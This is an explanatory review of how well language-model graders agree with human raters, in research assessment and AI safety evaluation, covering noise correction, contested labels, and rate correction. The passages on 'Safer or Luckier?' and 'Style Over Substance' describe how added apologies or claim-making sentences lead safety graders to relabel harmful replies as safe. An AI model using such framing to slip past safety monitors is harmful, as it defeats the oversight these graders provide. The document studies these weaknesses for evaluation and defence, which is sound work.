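On 10,000 examples of a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best model agreed with the combined labels 91.9% of the time, while the annotators' accuracy was at most about 87.9%. Xu and colleagues put the confidence that the model was better above 99.9%. On 1,821 film reviews labelled positive or negative, the best model also scored higher, 97.1% to 93.9%, but the confidence that it was better was at most 62%.

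By this method, the grader in *Intent Laundering* fails on safety, with 90% against about 91%. It passes on practicality, with 94% against 88%, but 100 responses are too few for the method to give any confidence in that result.

The condition on the model's mistakes is also doubtful in safety evaluations. Suppose a response opens with a refusal and then gives dangerous instructions, and both the people and the grader stop reading at the refusal. The grader will repeat the people's mistake, and its agreement with them will overstate its accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that their assumptions held in two tests that involved counting coloured shapes, where they knew the correct answers. For other tasks, they advise checking the assumptions against a small set of labels known to be correct.

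### Where the assumptions fail

The correction for noise treats everything raters share as the value worth measuring. If reviewers all favour famous universities, that preference becomes part of T. Suppose one third of the UK reviewers' 0.24 came from such a bias and the rest from the quality of the applications, with the two unrelated. A grader that judged quality perfectly would correlate with a reviewer at 0.40, while a less accurate grader that also reproduced the bias would reach 0.49.

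Cumlin's check cannot detect a bias that all the raters share, because dividing them at random leaves the bias in both groups and the groups' scores still agree. The correction would not work for the UK panellists, because they had all seen the same earlier scores, which creates a similar problem.

High reliability within one group of raters also does not show that another group would give similar scores. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers each scored the same summaries reliably, but the two panels' scores were almost unrelated.

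Raters also differ in strictness and skill. Differences in strictness do little harm to the method, because Pieper and Voran show that individual biases add only noise as long as they cancel out across raters. Differences in skill matter more, because R1 describes an average rater. Uehara's automated score beat most of the trained raters, but about one in five did better than the score.

### Agreement as a minimum standard

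The agreement test is still useful. If a grader correlates with individual raters at least as well as they correlate with each other, then q√R1 is at least R1, so q is at least √R1. This means the grader tracks the raters' shared value at least as well as a single rater does, but only if the grader's errors are unrelated to each rater's own.

Huang and colleagues ran this form of the test by comparing their grader with individual annotators. The grader's kappa was 0.71 in the first check, compared with 0.76 between annotators, which suggests that it is about as good as one annotator, or slightly worse. This does not mean that a better grader would be limited to 0.76.

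When the reference is a panel's mean, the pass mark has to be higher, because a person from outside the panel would correlate with that mean at √(R1 × Rk) and a grader should do at least as well. For the mean of three UK reviewers, the pass mark is 0.34 and the attainable correlation is 0.70. The model's correlation of 0.26 is below both.

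## The case that contested labels have no single ceiling

The correction for noise assumes that each item has one true value and that raters differ only in their errors. On some questions, people disagree because they hold different standards, and they would give the same answers again next month. Labels on such questions are contested, and any ceiling calculated from them holds only for the people who supplied them and the question they answered.

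Suppose 60% of people in one country consider a response unsafe and would always say so, while 30% do in another. A grader that calls the response unsafe will agree with 60% of people in the first country and 30% in the second. If it calls the response safe, it will agree with 40% and 70%. However much the grader improves, its agreement on this response cannot exceed 60% in the first country or 70% in the second.

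### One grader and two panels

Narayanan measured how much the choice of panel matters, using SummEval, a public set of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 automatic systems. A panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had already rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 32B, a downloadable language model, rate the same summaries, and compared its scores with each panel's mean.

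| Correlation | Grader with experts | Grader with crowd | Experts with crowd | One expert with the other two | One crowdworker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The crowdworkers agreed well with each other, so random clicking doesn't explain their near-zero correlation with the grader. A weak grader doesn't explain it either, because the experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the grader did. Narayanan also tested smaller versions of the model. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest version to 0.55 for the largest, which was 64 times the size, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05.

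The grader matched the experts on relevance about as well as one expert matched the other two. It would therefore pass a test of agreement with the experts, although it has a slight advantage because it was compared with three experts and each expert with only two. The same scores would badly fail a test of agreement with the crowd.

Correcting for noise cannot reveal the problem, because the correction uses only how consistently each panel agrees with itself. On coherence, panel reliability is 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so an error-free grader could correlate at 0.89 with the experts and 0.91 with the crowdworkers, and both panels look like good references. A researcher with only the experts' ratings would divide the grader's observed correlation of 0.57 by 0.89 and estimate that it correlates at 0.64 with the value the experts share, while a researcher with only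 the crowdworkers' ratings would get 0.03 and discard the same grader.

The mean coherence scores of the expert and crowd panels correlate at only 0.04, so no grader could correlate with both above about 0.72. A grader that reached 0.89 with the experts could reach at most about 0.49 with the crowd.

Narayanan also used a statistic called η² to measure what share of the variation in each panel's scores was accounted for by the system that wrote the summary, and what share by the source article. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what randomly shuffled scores would give. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, against about 6% by chance, so the crowdworkers were responding partly to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. Their scores are reliable, but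 they don't help decide which system writes the best summaries.

A safety study that compares several models could run the same check on its human labels. If the labels vary with the prompt but not with the model that answered it, they cannot be used to rank the models. Labels that pass the check could still be invalid, because raters might be telling the models apart by the length or tone of their answers.

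The study does not establish why the panels differ. Both received the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores during the second. Their agreement rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that allows for any number of raters. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores, and reached 0.49, higher than the experts' first-round figure. Some of the experts' consistency may therefore come from the two-round procedure.

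The evidence also comes from one set of news summaries and one family of models. Narayanan examined 13 datasets that researchers use to validate graders and found no other that allowed the full check on individual items. The study is convincing evidence that agreement depends on the panel, but weaker evidence of lasting differences in standards, because the crowdworkers may have understood the task differently.

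### Safety labels from a large and varied pool

The best-known source on disagreement about safety is *DICES Dataset* (2023), which describes 1,340 chatbot conversations with more than 2.5 million safety ratings from large, deliberately varied groups of people. In the DICES-350 part, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke the chatbot. The number of conversations is small, and the demographic categories are broad, with only three age groups and five ethnic groups.

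Agreement on DICES-350 is low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.20. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) investigates why by fitting a separate statistical model to each person's labels. Some people judged the whole conversation, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's last reply. Some called a reply unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject instead of refusing or contradicting the user. Others objected to follow-up questions that encouraged the user to keep discussing a controversial topic. Priorities also differed systematically between demographic groups.

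Better instructions could correct the first problem, and a developer could decide whether changing the subject is an acceptable response. The alpha of 0.20 therefore reflects misunderstandings and gaps in the instructions as well as real differences in values.

Narayanan mentions an earlier analysis of DICES in which demographic groups differed in where they drew the line between safe and unsafe, not in which conversations they flagged. Narayanan gives no figures, but if the analysis is right, the problem is easier than with the summaries, because a grader that scores each response could serve every group by using a different cut-off for each.

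A grader that gives only a label has to use one cut-off. Suppose one group considers 10% of responses unsafe, and another considers the same 10% and a further 15% unsafe. A grader that matches the first group perfectly will agree with the second on only 85% of responses. Somebody has to choose the cut-off, as Golchin and Wetter did when they counted "moderately unsafe" responses as safe.

An agreement test on the whole pool can hide such differences. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that draws three people's labels for each item, replaces one with the grader's label, and measures how much agreement within the trio changes. It repeats this on many resampled sets of items. By default, a grader passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% significance level, a rise in disagreement of 10% or more. On DICES-350, where disagreement is 0.80, agreement could fall from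 0.20 to just above 0.12 and stay within that limit.

Omar and colleagues tested 11 language models on DICES-350, and four passed when each used its best prompting method. The researchers then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters.

Omar and colleagues interpret the failures as misalignment with that group. They may be right, but failing this kind of test means only that the data could not rule out an unacceptable loss. With 13 groups and four graders, some failures could have happened by chance, and three failures in the same group are not independent evidence because they all rely on the same human labels.

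Their simulations support the general point better. The simulated raters were split into a larger and a smaller group with different correct answers. Graders that followed the larger group usually passed the pooled test, while those that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. When opinion is divided like this, passing a pooled test mostly shows that a grader agrees with the majority.

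*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that telling graders to answer as members of a particular group had little effect on average, but only because it moved them closer to some groups' judgements and further from others', especially those of minority groups. A laboratory that needs to know what a group thinks therefore still has to ask its members.

### When the crowd and the researchers disagree

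Researchers sometimes treat their own labels as correct and use them to check crowd workers' labels. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that read a user's emails and files and send a message on the user's behalf. They recruited 599 people to judge whether the messages leaked private information or omitted something the task required. Pairs of people agreed at a kappa of 0.56 on leaks and 0.12 on omissions, although their raw agreement was similar, at 78% and 76%. Most of the gap in kappa is because people marked omissions in only 16.5% of responses.

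The researchers labelled 60 responses themselves. The crowd's majority label matched theirs at a kappa of 0.62 on leaks and 0.39 on omissions. GPT-5.5, without seeing any of the crowd's labels, reached 0.59 and 0.31. GPT-5.5 was almost level with the crowd on leaks, but with only 60 responses the margin of error is at least 0.2 either way.

It is unclear what the crowd's 0.62 measures. Tamber and colleagues call their own labels "gold labels", which implies that the crowd was wrong wherever it differed. But they also argue that human judgement partly defines what a privacy violation is, and that privacy norms "may be pluralistic, not just noisy". If so, some of the differences are not errors, and the data don't show how many. Differences over omissions are easier to explain, because the crowd had not seen the emails and files that the agent had read and could notice a missing fact mainly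 by comparing two responses to the same request.

Model graders can also learn a panel's standard. When Tamber and colleagues gave four graders the crowd's labels and explanations for one response to a request, the graders' average kappa with the researchers for leaks on the other response rose from 0.45 to 0.54. In a separate test on new responses, agreement among graders was 0.71 with the crowd's comments on earlier responses to the same request and 0.47 without them. A model's agreement with people therefore depends on the information it is given about their standard as well as on its ability.

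### Items with more than one defensible answer

Sometimes a single person would accept either answer, for example because the text lacks context or the instructions don't say what "toxic" covers. Most studies make raters choose one answer, but Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that raters in this position should be free to mark every answer they find reasonable.

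Forcing people to label every response either safe or unsafe can lead a laboratory to choose the wrong grader. Suppose a laboratory has 100 responses, of which 60 are clearly safe, 20 are clearly unsafe and 20 could reasonably be called either. When people have to choose, they call the last 20 safe. Grader A also calls them safe, but misses 5 of the clearly unsafe responses. Grader B makes no mistakes on the clear responses and calls the last 20 unsafe. Grader A agrees with people on 95% of responses and grader B on 80%, so the laboratory chooses grader A. But if the laboratory wants to catch every response that could reasonably be called unsafe, grader A labels only 75 responses correctly, while grader B labels all 100 correctly.

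One answer per person does not give enough information to avoid this mistake. Suppose 20% of people think only "unsafe" is a reasonable label for a response, 50% think only "safe" is, and 30% accept both and choose between them at random. The result is 35% "unsafe" and 65% "safe". The split would be the same if 35% accepted only "unsafe" and 65% accepted only "safe", but half of the people in the first case find "unsafe" reasonable, compared with 35% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one cannot recover the sets of answers people find acceptable from forced choices unless the instructions specify what to choose whenever more than one answer is acceptable, for example with a clearly defined "maybe" option.

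The researchers then compared commercial models as graders on tasks such as judging toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In the paper's final version, which covers 11 tasks and nine models, the grader chosen using standard agreement measures performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using their method. An earlier version, with eight models, gives an example involving toxic comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by standard agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the researchers allowed for more than one acceptable answer, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

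These losses depend on an assumption about how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, because the datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. On one task, the estimated chance that a model that gave a negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53% across models. Nobody knows whether people vary as much, so the 31% shows how large the loss could be, not how large it usually is.

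If a laboratory has only forced-choice answers, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the split of people's answers with the split of the grader's repeated answers. This comparison worked almost as well as their own method until the assumed chance that people would also accept the other answer reached about 20% to 30%. Changing the question can also help. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, concluded from a pilot study that making people choose the more reasonable of two reasonable replies lowers their agreement, so they asked about each reply separately.

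### Separating slips from stable opinion

To find out how much disagreement is lasting, researchers can ask the same person twice. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled an item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Any other label is a slip. With two possible labels and a probability f of slipping each time, a person contradicts themselves when exactly one of their two answers is a slip. The rate of self-contradiction is therefore

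r = 2f(1 − f)

and the slip rate is

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If a share p of raters call an item toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

(p − f) / (1 − 2f)

Their main example is a set of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, which includes about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, people who labeled the same comment again contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which implies that about 18% of labels were slips. Removing the slips turns a 60–40 split into roughly 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains.

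Gordon and colleagues then calculated how a classifier would perform if it always gave the majority label. It matches the majority perfectly by definition, but it found only 49% of the cases in which a person's primary label for a comment was toxic, because the majority had often outvoted that person. The majority label matched 63% of primary labels on the credibility of news articles, up from 49% before the correction. On adult content, the correction raised the figure only from 79.1% to 79.5%, so hardly any of that disagreement came from slips. The figure was 99.7% for identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, which suggests that the method does not create the appearance of lasting disagreement where there is little.

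Having the three experts label the same 100 responses again a month later would also help explain the 82% agreement in *Intent Laundering*. If their disagreements came only from independent slips or from guessing on hard cases, each expert would contradict their own earlier label on about 18% of responses, as often as the experts contradict each other. If the disagreements came from stable opinions, the experts would repeat nearly all their labels. A larger panel would then give a better count of opinions but would not bring the experts closer to agreement.

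Raters can give the same label every time without having considered it carefully. If a DICES rater misunderstands the task and always judges the whole conversation, their labels will be consistent, and this method will count the misunderstanding as an opinion. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes slips look rarer than they are. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who changes their answer might accept either label, in which case the change is not a slip.

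They checked the method on 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times. The estimated slip rate was 11%, close to the 10% they observed. But the correction brought the measured accuracy only 27% closer to the figure based on people's most frequent labels. The method is useful for telling whether disagreement is mostly lasting, but less reliable for adjusting accuracy precisely.

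### Fixing one policy

A developer can reply to all of these findings by choosing a standard. A company that offers a chatbot has to decide what the chatbot may say about drug doses, and a regulator may set rules for a whole industry. Neither has to wait until everyone agrees. The REF's panels likewise agree on grade boundaries before they start. Once there is a policy, the grader should be judged on whether it applies that policy correctly, and disagreement from someone who would have drawn the line elsewhere is not evidence that the grader is wrong.

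This is a strong reply, and some research on disagreement supports it. Guerdan and colleagues want a grader's user to decide how it treats ambiguous items, and their first recommendation is to write instructions that settle such cases. Omar and colleagues point out that most studies need a single answer for each item, and they designed their main test for that purpose.

If a laboratory asks a grader only whether a response is "safe", the grader will apply whatever definition it has learned, so avoiding the choice of definition is not neutral. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual graders were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with each other, and concluded that different models have no common definition of safety.

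Once a laboratory has fixed a policy, the reference labels should come from people who know the policy and have practised applying it, rather than from the general public. Low agreement among the public does not limit how well a grader can apply the policy. If the trained readers often disagree, the laboratory should first check whether the policy is unclear.

The reply settles which standard counts, but people who accept the same standard can still read a response differently. Suppose a policy forbids practical help with making a weapon, and a response names the right materials but gives the wrong quantities. One reader may call that practical help and another may not, even if they share the same values. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which expert moderators of a single Reddit forum agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.46 and disagreed about 29% of the removed posts.

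More detailed rules will resolve some of these cases, but the evidence on how many is mixed. In the political science texts that Nakamura and colleagues studied, clearer instructions increased agreement, but Gordon and colleagues cite research in which giving people a definition of hate speech did little to increase it. A developer can also have the people who wrote the policy rule on borderline cases, provided they do so before they see the grader's answers. Each ruling then becomes part of the policy, and the developer can test the grader on it. New responses will still raise cases that no ruling covers, and even trained readers may reach different, defensible answers on them.

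A rate measured under a fixed policy is the share of responses that break that policy. It does not measure how many responses the public, or any group within it, would consider unsafe. Two developers with different policies could report very different rates for the same responses, even if both had accurate graders.

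## Whether a grader that matches human agreement is fit to use

Even when a laboratory has settled its policy, a grader that agrees with trained readers about as well as they agree with each other may not be fit to replace one, although defenders of the agreement test would allow it. One grader may judge what a response contains, while another relies on something that usually accompanies harmful content, such as the absence of an apology. Both can do equally well on the responses that people check and very differently on the rest. Graders with the same level of agreement can also make different kinds of mistakes, which affects whether a total built from their labels is useful.

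### Scores that need little of the article

Models that score research do about as well with a title and abstract as with the full text. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude from this that the models' scores for the 58 Sheffield articles are "a guess rather than an evaluation", because an abstract contains too little information to evaluate an article. Gemini 2.0 Flash almost always gave the PDFs three stars, and it discriminated better when it saw only titles and abstracts.

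The models' written reports support this conclusion. One report, based on an article's abstract, criticised the article for not describing its participants or data coding, although the full text described both. A human review of another study found that its results might be useful where the study took place but were unlikely to matter elsewhere, while Gemini's report credited it with "international excellence".

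Similar correlations from abstracts and full texts don't prove that the models are guessing. Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to find what matters in a long document, and that an abstract may summarise strengths that a journal's reviewers have already confirmed. With 58 articles, the study could also have missed a moderate gain from reading the full text.

*Assessing research with AI support* describes a more direct, early test in which Thelwall gave ChatGPT-4 a fake article on whether squirrel surgeons generate more citation impact. ChatGPT called the work highly innovative and suggested three stars, or sometimes four, although it correctly answered a separate question about whether squirrels can write research articles. Yet the average of 15 ChatGPT scores correlated at 0.5 with Thelwall's grades for 51 of Thelwall's papers. The model is long out of date, but the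 test shows why agreement on ordinary articles is weak evidence that a grader would notice a serious flaw. Few ordinary articles have a flaw like this one, so a grader that misses it loses little agreement.

### Style and claims of novelty

A grader may also respond to how authors write. In their study of style, Kousha and Thelwall measured the complexity of abstracts by word and sentence length. More complex abstracts had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the REF's 34 fields. They came from departments with significantly higher average grades in only nine fields, and lower ones in six.

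Using department averages weakens correlations, which may explain part of this difference, but that alone would not make a positive correlation negative. The difference also appears when Thelwall's grades for individual articles replace the averages. In clinical medicine, complexity correlated at 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and at 0.12 with Thelwall's.

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched the abstracts of about 99,000 REF articles for 282 phrases such as "a novel approach". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one. On average, ChatGPT scored these articles 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher than the rest, depending on the main panel, and the gap was largest for originality. Relative to their departments' averages, ChatGPT also ranked these articles higher than the others in 33 of the 34 fields.

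This association may exist even if the wording itself has no effect on scores, because researchers who do original work have good reason to call it original, and the REF's criteria reward originality. To find out whether the wording raises scores, researchers have to change it and keep the research the same. Kousha and Thelwall summarise several small experiments that did so. In one, researchers rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty more assertive or cautious, and five models reviewed them. Assertive claims generally raised the scores and cautious ones generally lowered them, though the effect varied between models. Most of these experiments used machine learning papers, so there is evidence that wording affects scores in that field, but only an association for REF articles.

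### Surface features in safety evaluations

In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who both work at Cohere, tested 11 models from the 2024 generation for similar shortcuts in safety grading. They showed each model a response beside a copy that differed only in a surface feature, such as an added apology, and asked which was safer, where the correct answer was a tie. When GPT-4 Turbo graded, the apologetic copy won 97 percentage points more often than the original. Cohere's Command R Plus almost always judged the two equally safe, but when the company's smaller Command R graded, the apologetic copy won 49 points less often than the original.

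The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to every response from one model changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the two responses changed it by up to 29 points.

Testing agreement with people would not have revealed these weaknesses. The 11 models matched the majority choice of three trained annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, and the models that agreed more often were not consistently less sensitive to surface features. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the hypothetical example of a set of human labels in which 80% of the safe responses contain an apology. A grader that checked only for apologies would score well on that set, so high agreement would not establish that a grader can recognise harm.

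Newer graders are often more robust. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after 600 otherwise unchanged chatbot replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. They tested seven graders based on language models and a simple keyword rule. Sentences that changed only the tone overturned about 2% of correct verdicts for the two most sensitive language models and at most 0.6% for the others.

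Sentences that also made a claim caused larger errors in some graders. One such sentence led one grader to change a fifth of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", while another changed only 0.4%. The two had agreed on 94% of the original replies, so an agreement test on ordinary replies would probably have shown little difference between them.

Running the weaker grader three times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped, because it usually repeated the mistake. When Zhou and colleagues instead told the same model to ignore tone and framing and judge only the harmful content, the error rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. A laboratory can therefore find and reduce some of these weaknesses, but it has to test for them separately.

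*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they mostly kept to their built-in definition of safety, even when told to use another. A grader may therefore agree with people only because its definition happens to match the laboratory's policy, and it could stop agreeing when the policy changes.

A single agreement figure can also hide a subject that the grader handles badly. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found models more reliable on overt harm, such as violence, than on advice in regulated areas, such as finance. If most of the responses people check are about violence, the figure is weak evidence of how well the grader judges financial advice.

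### Errors that models share

Combining several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the Swedish grant data from *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, models agreed with each other (0.34) more than with the reviewers (0.22). The measurement-error model roughly estimates how much the models share that the reviewers do not.

Suppose the models have nothing in common except the value that reviewers also recognise. If two models correlate at 0.34, each correlates with that value at √0.34, or 0.58. Two panels of reviewers correlated at 0.62, so a panel's score correlates with the value at √0.62, or 0.79. The models should therefore correlate with the panels at 0.58 × 0.79, or about 0.46, which is twice the observed figure. The interval for the panels' correlation is wide, from 0.32 to 0.81, but even the lower end gives an expected figure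 of 0.33.

The tendencies the models share may not be mistakes. The models saw only the text of each proposal, while the reviewers may also have known the applicants and their laboratories. But averaging the models' scores would preserve any tendency they share, including a preference for a particular style.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried to choose models whose biases would offset each other. Their most robust jury combined three models, including one that favoured the first response in a pair and one that favoured the second. Apologies and the order of the responses still affected its judgments.

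### Totals in which errors cancel

Many people who use a grader never look at its individual labels. The REF publishes results for whole departments, and a safety evaluation often reports a single rate. Random mistakes matter less in these aggregate results. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant gave GPT-4 Turbo the same pairs again, it changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but the resulting win rates changed by only 0.5%.

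Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, made this case for using citations in the REF. The *Metric Tide* report of 2015 had compared citations with REF grades article by article, found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4, and concluded that metrics should support expert judgement, not replace it. Traag and Waltman replied that the REF exists to assess institutions, so researchers should measure agreement at that level, where errors may "cancel out".

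They compared each department's share of four-star outputs in 2014 with its share of articles among the 10% most cited in their field and year. In physics, the two shares correlated at 0.86. After they converted the citation shares to the REF's scale, these typically differed from the four-star shares by almost 3 percentage points. They judged such figures against how closely a second round of peer review would have matched the first, which is in effect an agreement test for whole departments. Nobody had run a second round, so they simulated one under assumed levels of uncertainty. Their conclusion that citations did about as well as peer review in physics depends on those assumptions.

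They also warn against relying on correlations between totals. A large department will usually have more four-star outputs and more highly cited articles than a small one, whatever its quality, so the two totals rise together. In mathematics, the totals correlated at 0.96, but the shares of each department's outputs correlated at only 0.39. In biology, the totals correlated at 0.98, yet the typical department's total differed by 32%. The difference can be much larger for individual universities. In physics, grading by citations would have more than tripled Aberystwyth's number of four-star outputs and cut Oxford's by 22%.

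A trial for the UK's funding bodies gave similar results. In *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) used provisional REF 2021 grades to train machine-learning systems of an older kind than today's language models. The systems used 1,000 features of each article, including citations, journal, authors' records and words from the abstract. Even in the most predictable fields, they gave the right grade to only 65% to 72% of articles. In those fields, institutions' predicted and actual total scores correlated at 0.945 to 0.998, but their average scores per article correlated at only 0.664 to 0.906.

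Those high correlations between totals did not make the system acceptable. Using its predictions for just under a third of the articles would have changed the scores of some small submissions by up to 8%, which Thelwall and colleagues considered much too large. The predictions also tended to favour smaller and lower-scoring submissions.

Misclassification may explain part of the advantage for lower-scoring submissions, even when the error rate is the same for every group. Suppose a system rates articles as three or four stars and gets 30% of each group wrong. A department with 60% four-star articles will appear to have 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), while a department with 20% will appear to have 38%, because it has more three-star articles that the system can wrongly promote. The gap between the departments shrinks from 40 points to 16. Their order stays the same, so a correlation would not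 reveal the smaller gap, but funding based on these shares would move from the stronger department to the weaker one.

### Totals when unsafe responses are rare

The distortion is greater when one label is rare, as "unsafe" often is in safety evaluations. Suppose a laboratory grades 5,000 responses from each of two models, using a grader that catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

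| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 100 (2%) | 200 (4%) |
| Unsafe responses the grader flags | 80 | 160 |
| Safe responses the grader flags | 245 | 240 |
| Reported unsafe rate | 6.5% | 8% |
| Agreement with the correct labels | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The grader agrees with the correct labels about 95% of the time for model A, yet it reports more than three times the true rate of unsafe responses. Three quarters of its flags for that model are false alarms. Model B gives unsafe responses twice as often as model A, but its reported rate is less than a quarter higher.

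Graders that agree 95% of the time can also produce closely matching totals. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two graders from different companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 responses, with a kappa of 0.67. They called almost the same number of responses unsafe, so their disagreements must have nearly canceled out in the totals. Both totals could still be wrong, but a reader could not tell this case from model A's by the level of agreement alone.

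If the laboratory knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the result. Let p be the true share of unsafe responses, s the share of unsafe responses that the grader catches, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Then

reported rate = ps + (1 − p)f

and therefore

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For model A, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. For model B, it gives 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests.

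In practice, the laboratory has to estimate the grader's error rates, and a small random sample gives poor estimates. Only about six of 300 responses from model A would be unsafe, too few to measure the 80% detection rate precisely. The confidence interval for the 5% false-positive rate would run from about 3% to 8%. Even if the laboratory knew the detection rate exactly, uncertainty in the false-positive rate would leave the corrected rate of unsafe responses anywhere from zero to about 4.5%.

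The difference between the two models is much less sensitive to this uncertainty, provided that the grader has the same error rates on both. It equals the difference between the reported rates, divided by s − f. For any f between 3% and 8%, the result stays close to 2 percentage points, apart from sampling error. A laboratory can therefore tolerate more doubt about its grader's false alarms when comparing models than when estimating a model's true rate.

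To estimate the true rate more precisely, people could label all 325 of model A's flagged responses and a random 500 of the 4,675 that the grader passed. They would find 80 unsafe responses among the flagged responses and about two among the 500. Scaling those two up to all 4,675 gives about 19 missed responses, so the total rate is about 2%, with an interval of roughly 1.6% to 3%. This takes 825 human labels instead of 300, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the responses that the grader passed.

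Shortcuts can undermine the correction, because they can make a grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose model B opens most of its responses with an apology, and the grader catches only half of its unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of its safe ones. The grader then flags 3.9% of model B's responses and 6.5% of model A's, so the more dangerous model looks safer. Correcting model B's figure with the error rates measured on model A would give a negative number, so the laboratory would at least notice the problem. A smaller change in the error rates could reverse the order of the two models without producing a negative number.

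Laboratories need to check a grader's errors separately for each model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which graders' confidence predicted their accuracy less well on responses from different models and on responses to attacks.

Rankings are also unreliable when the models' scores are close. Zhou and colleagues found that graders disagreed on which of four models was safest, even before the team added any sentences to the replies. The replies came from a collection of attacks. Of those labelled harmful, the language-model graders judged 93% to 100% unsafe for each model, so the models were hard to tell apart.

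### Who decides how accurate is accurate enough

The 2022 trial shows that human agreement is only one possible standard. Authors in the same field had sometimes submitted the same article separately, and by a rough estimate the copies received the same grade 86% of the time. When panels in different fields graded the same article, the figure was about 54%, which Thelwall and colleagues attribute to differences in the fields' criteria. A system with 86% accuracy would have passed an agreement test based on the higher figure, but Thelwall said in December 2022 that the system would have to reach 95% to be viable.

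Thelwall was concerned about small submissions, where one or two mistakes can change a university's result. In a submission of ten articles, a system with 72% accuracy will make about three mistakes on average, and one with 95% accuracy will make one mistake for every two such submissions. A university with 250 articles could tolerate lower accuracy if the errors were random, but errors that mostly run in one direction would not average out even in a large submission.

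Thelwall and colleagues could raise accuracy to 85% by using predictions only where the system was confident and leaving the other articles to assessors. That would have spared assessors only 3,688 articles, or 2.7% of the journal articles in REF 2021, and the researchers still advised against it.

The right standard also depends on what would happen without the grader. In the most predictable fields, the system's predictions changed large institutions' results less than they would have changed if assessors had read only half the articles and doubled the scores. A system that falls short of human agreement can therefore still be the better option when full human grading isn't feasible.

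A small human sample can also estimate the rate of unsafe responses better than the grader. If people labelled 300 random responses from model A, they would find about six unsafe ones and could put the rate between roughly 1% and 4%. The grader's uncorrected figure for all 5,000 responses is 6.5%, which is above that range.

The same grader may still be useful for another purpose. A laboratory that wants examples of unsafe behaviour could save most of the reading by having people read only the 325 flagged responses, which include 80 of the 100 unsafe ones. But if the laboratory has to find every unsafe response, the grader fails because it misses 20. And if the laboratory will release a model only when the reported rate is below 1%, the grader is useless without correction, because it would report a rate of about 5% even for a perfectly safe model.

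For public decisions, accuracy may not be enough. Salmon (2026), in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*, quotes Research England's Catriona Firth as saying that any radical change to the REF would have to be "not just robust, but also widely perceived to be robust". Firth thought perceptions could limit the use of AI in the REF more than the models' ability to evaluate research, which is improving rapidly. Other speakers at the conference expected the ban on AI judgements to become harder to sustain. Research from 2025 had already found that some universities were building generative AI tools for their REF preparations.

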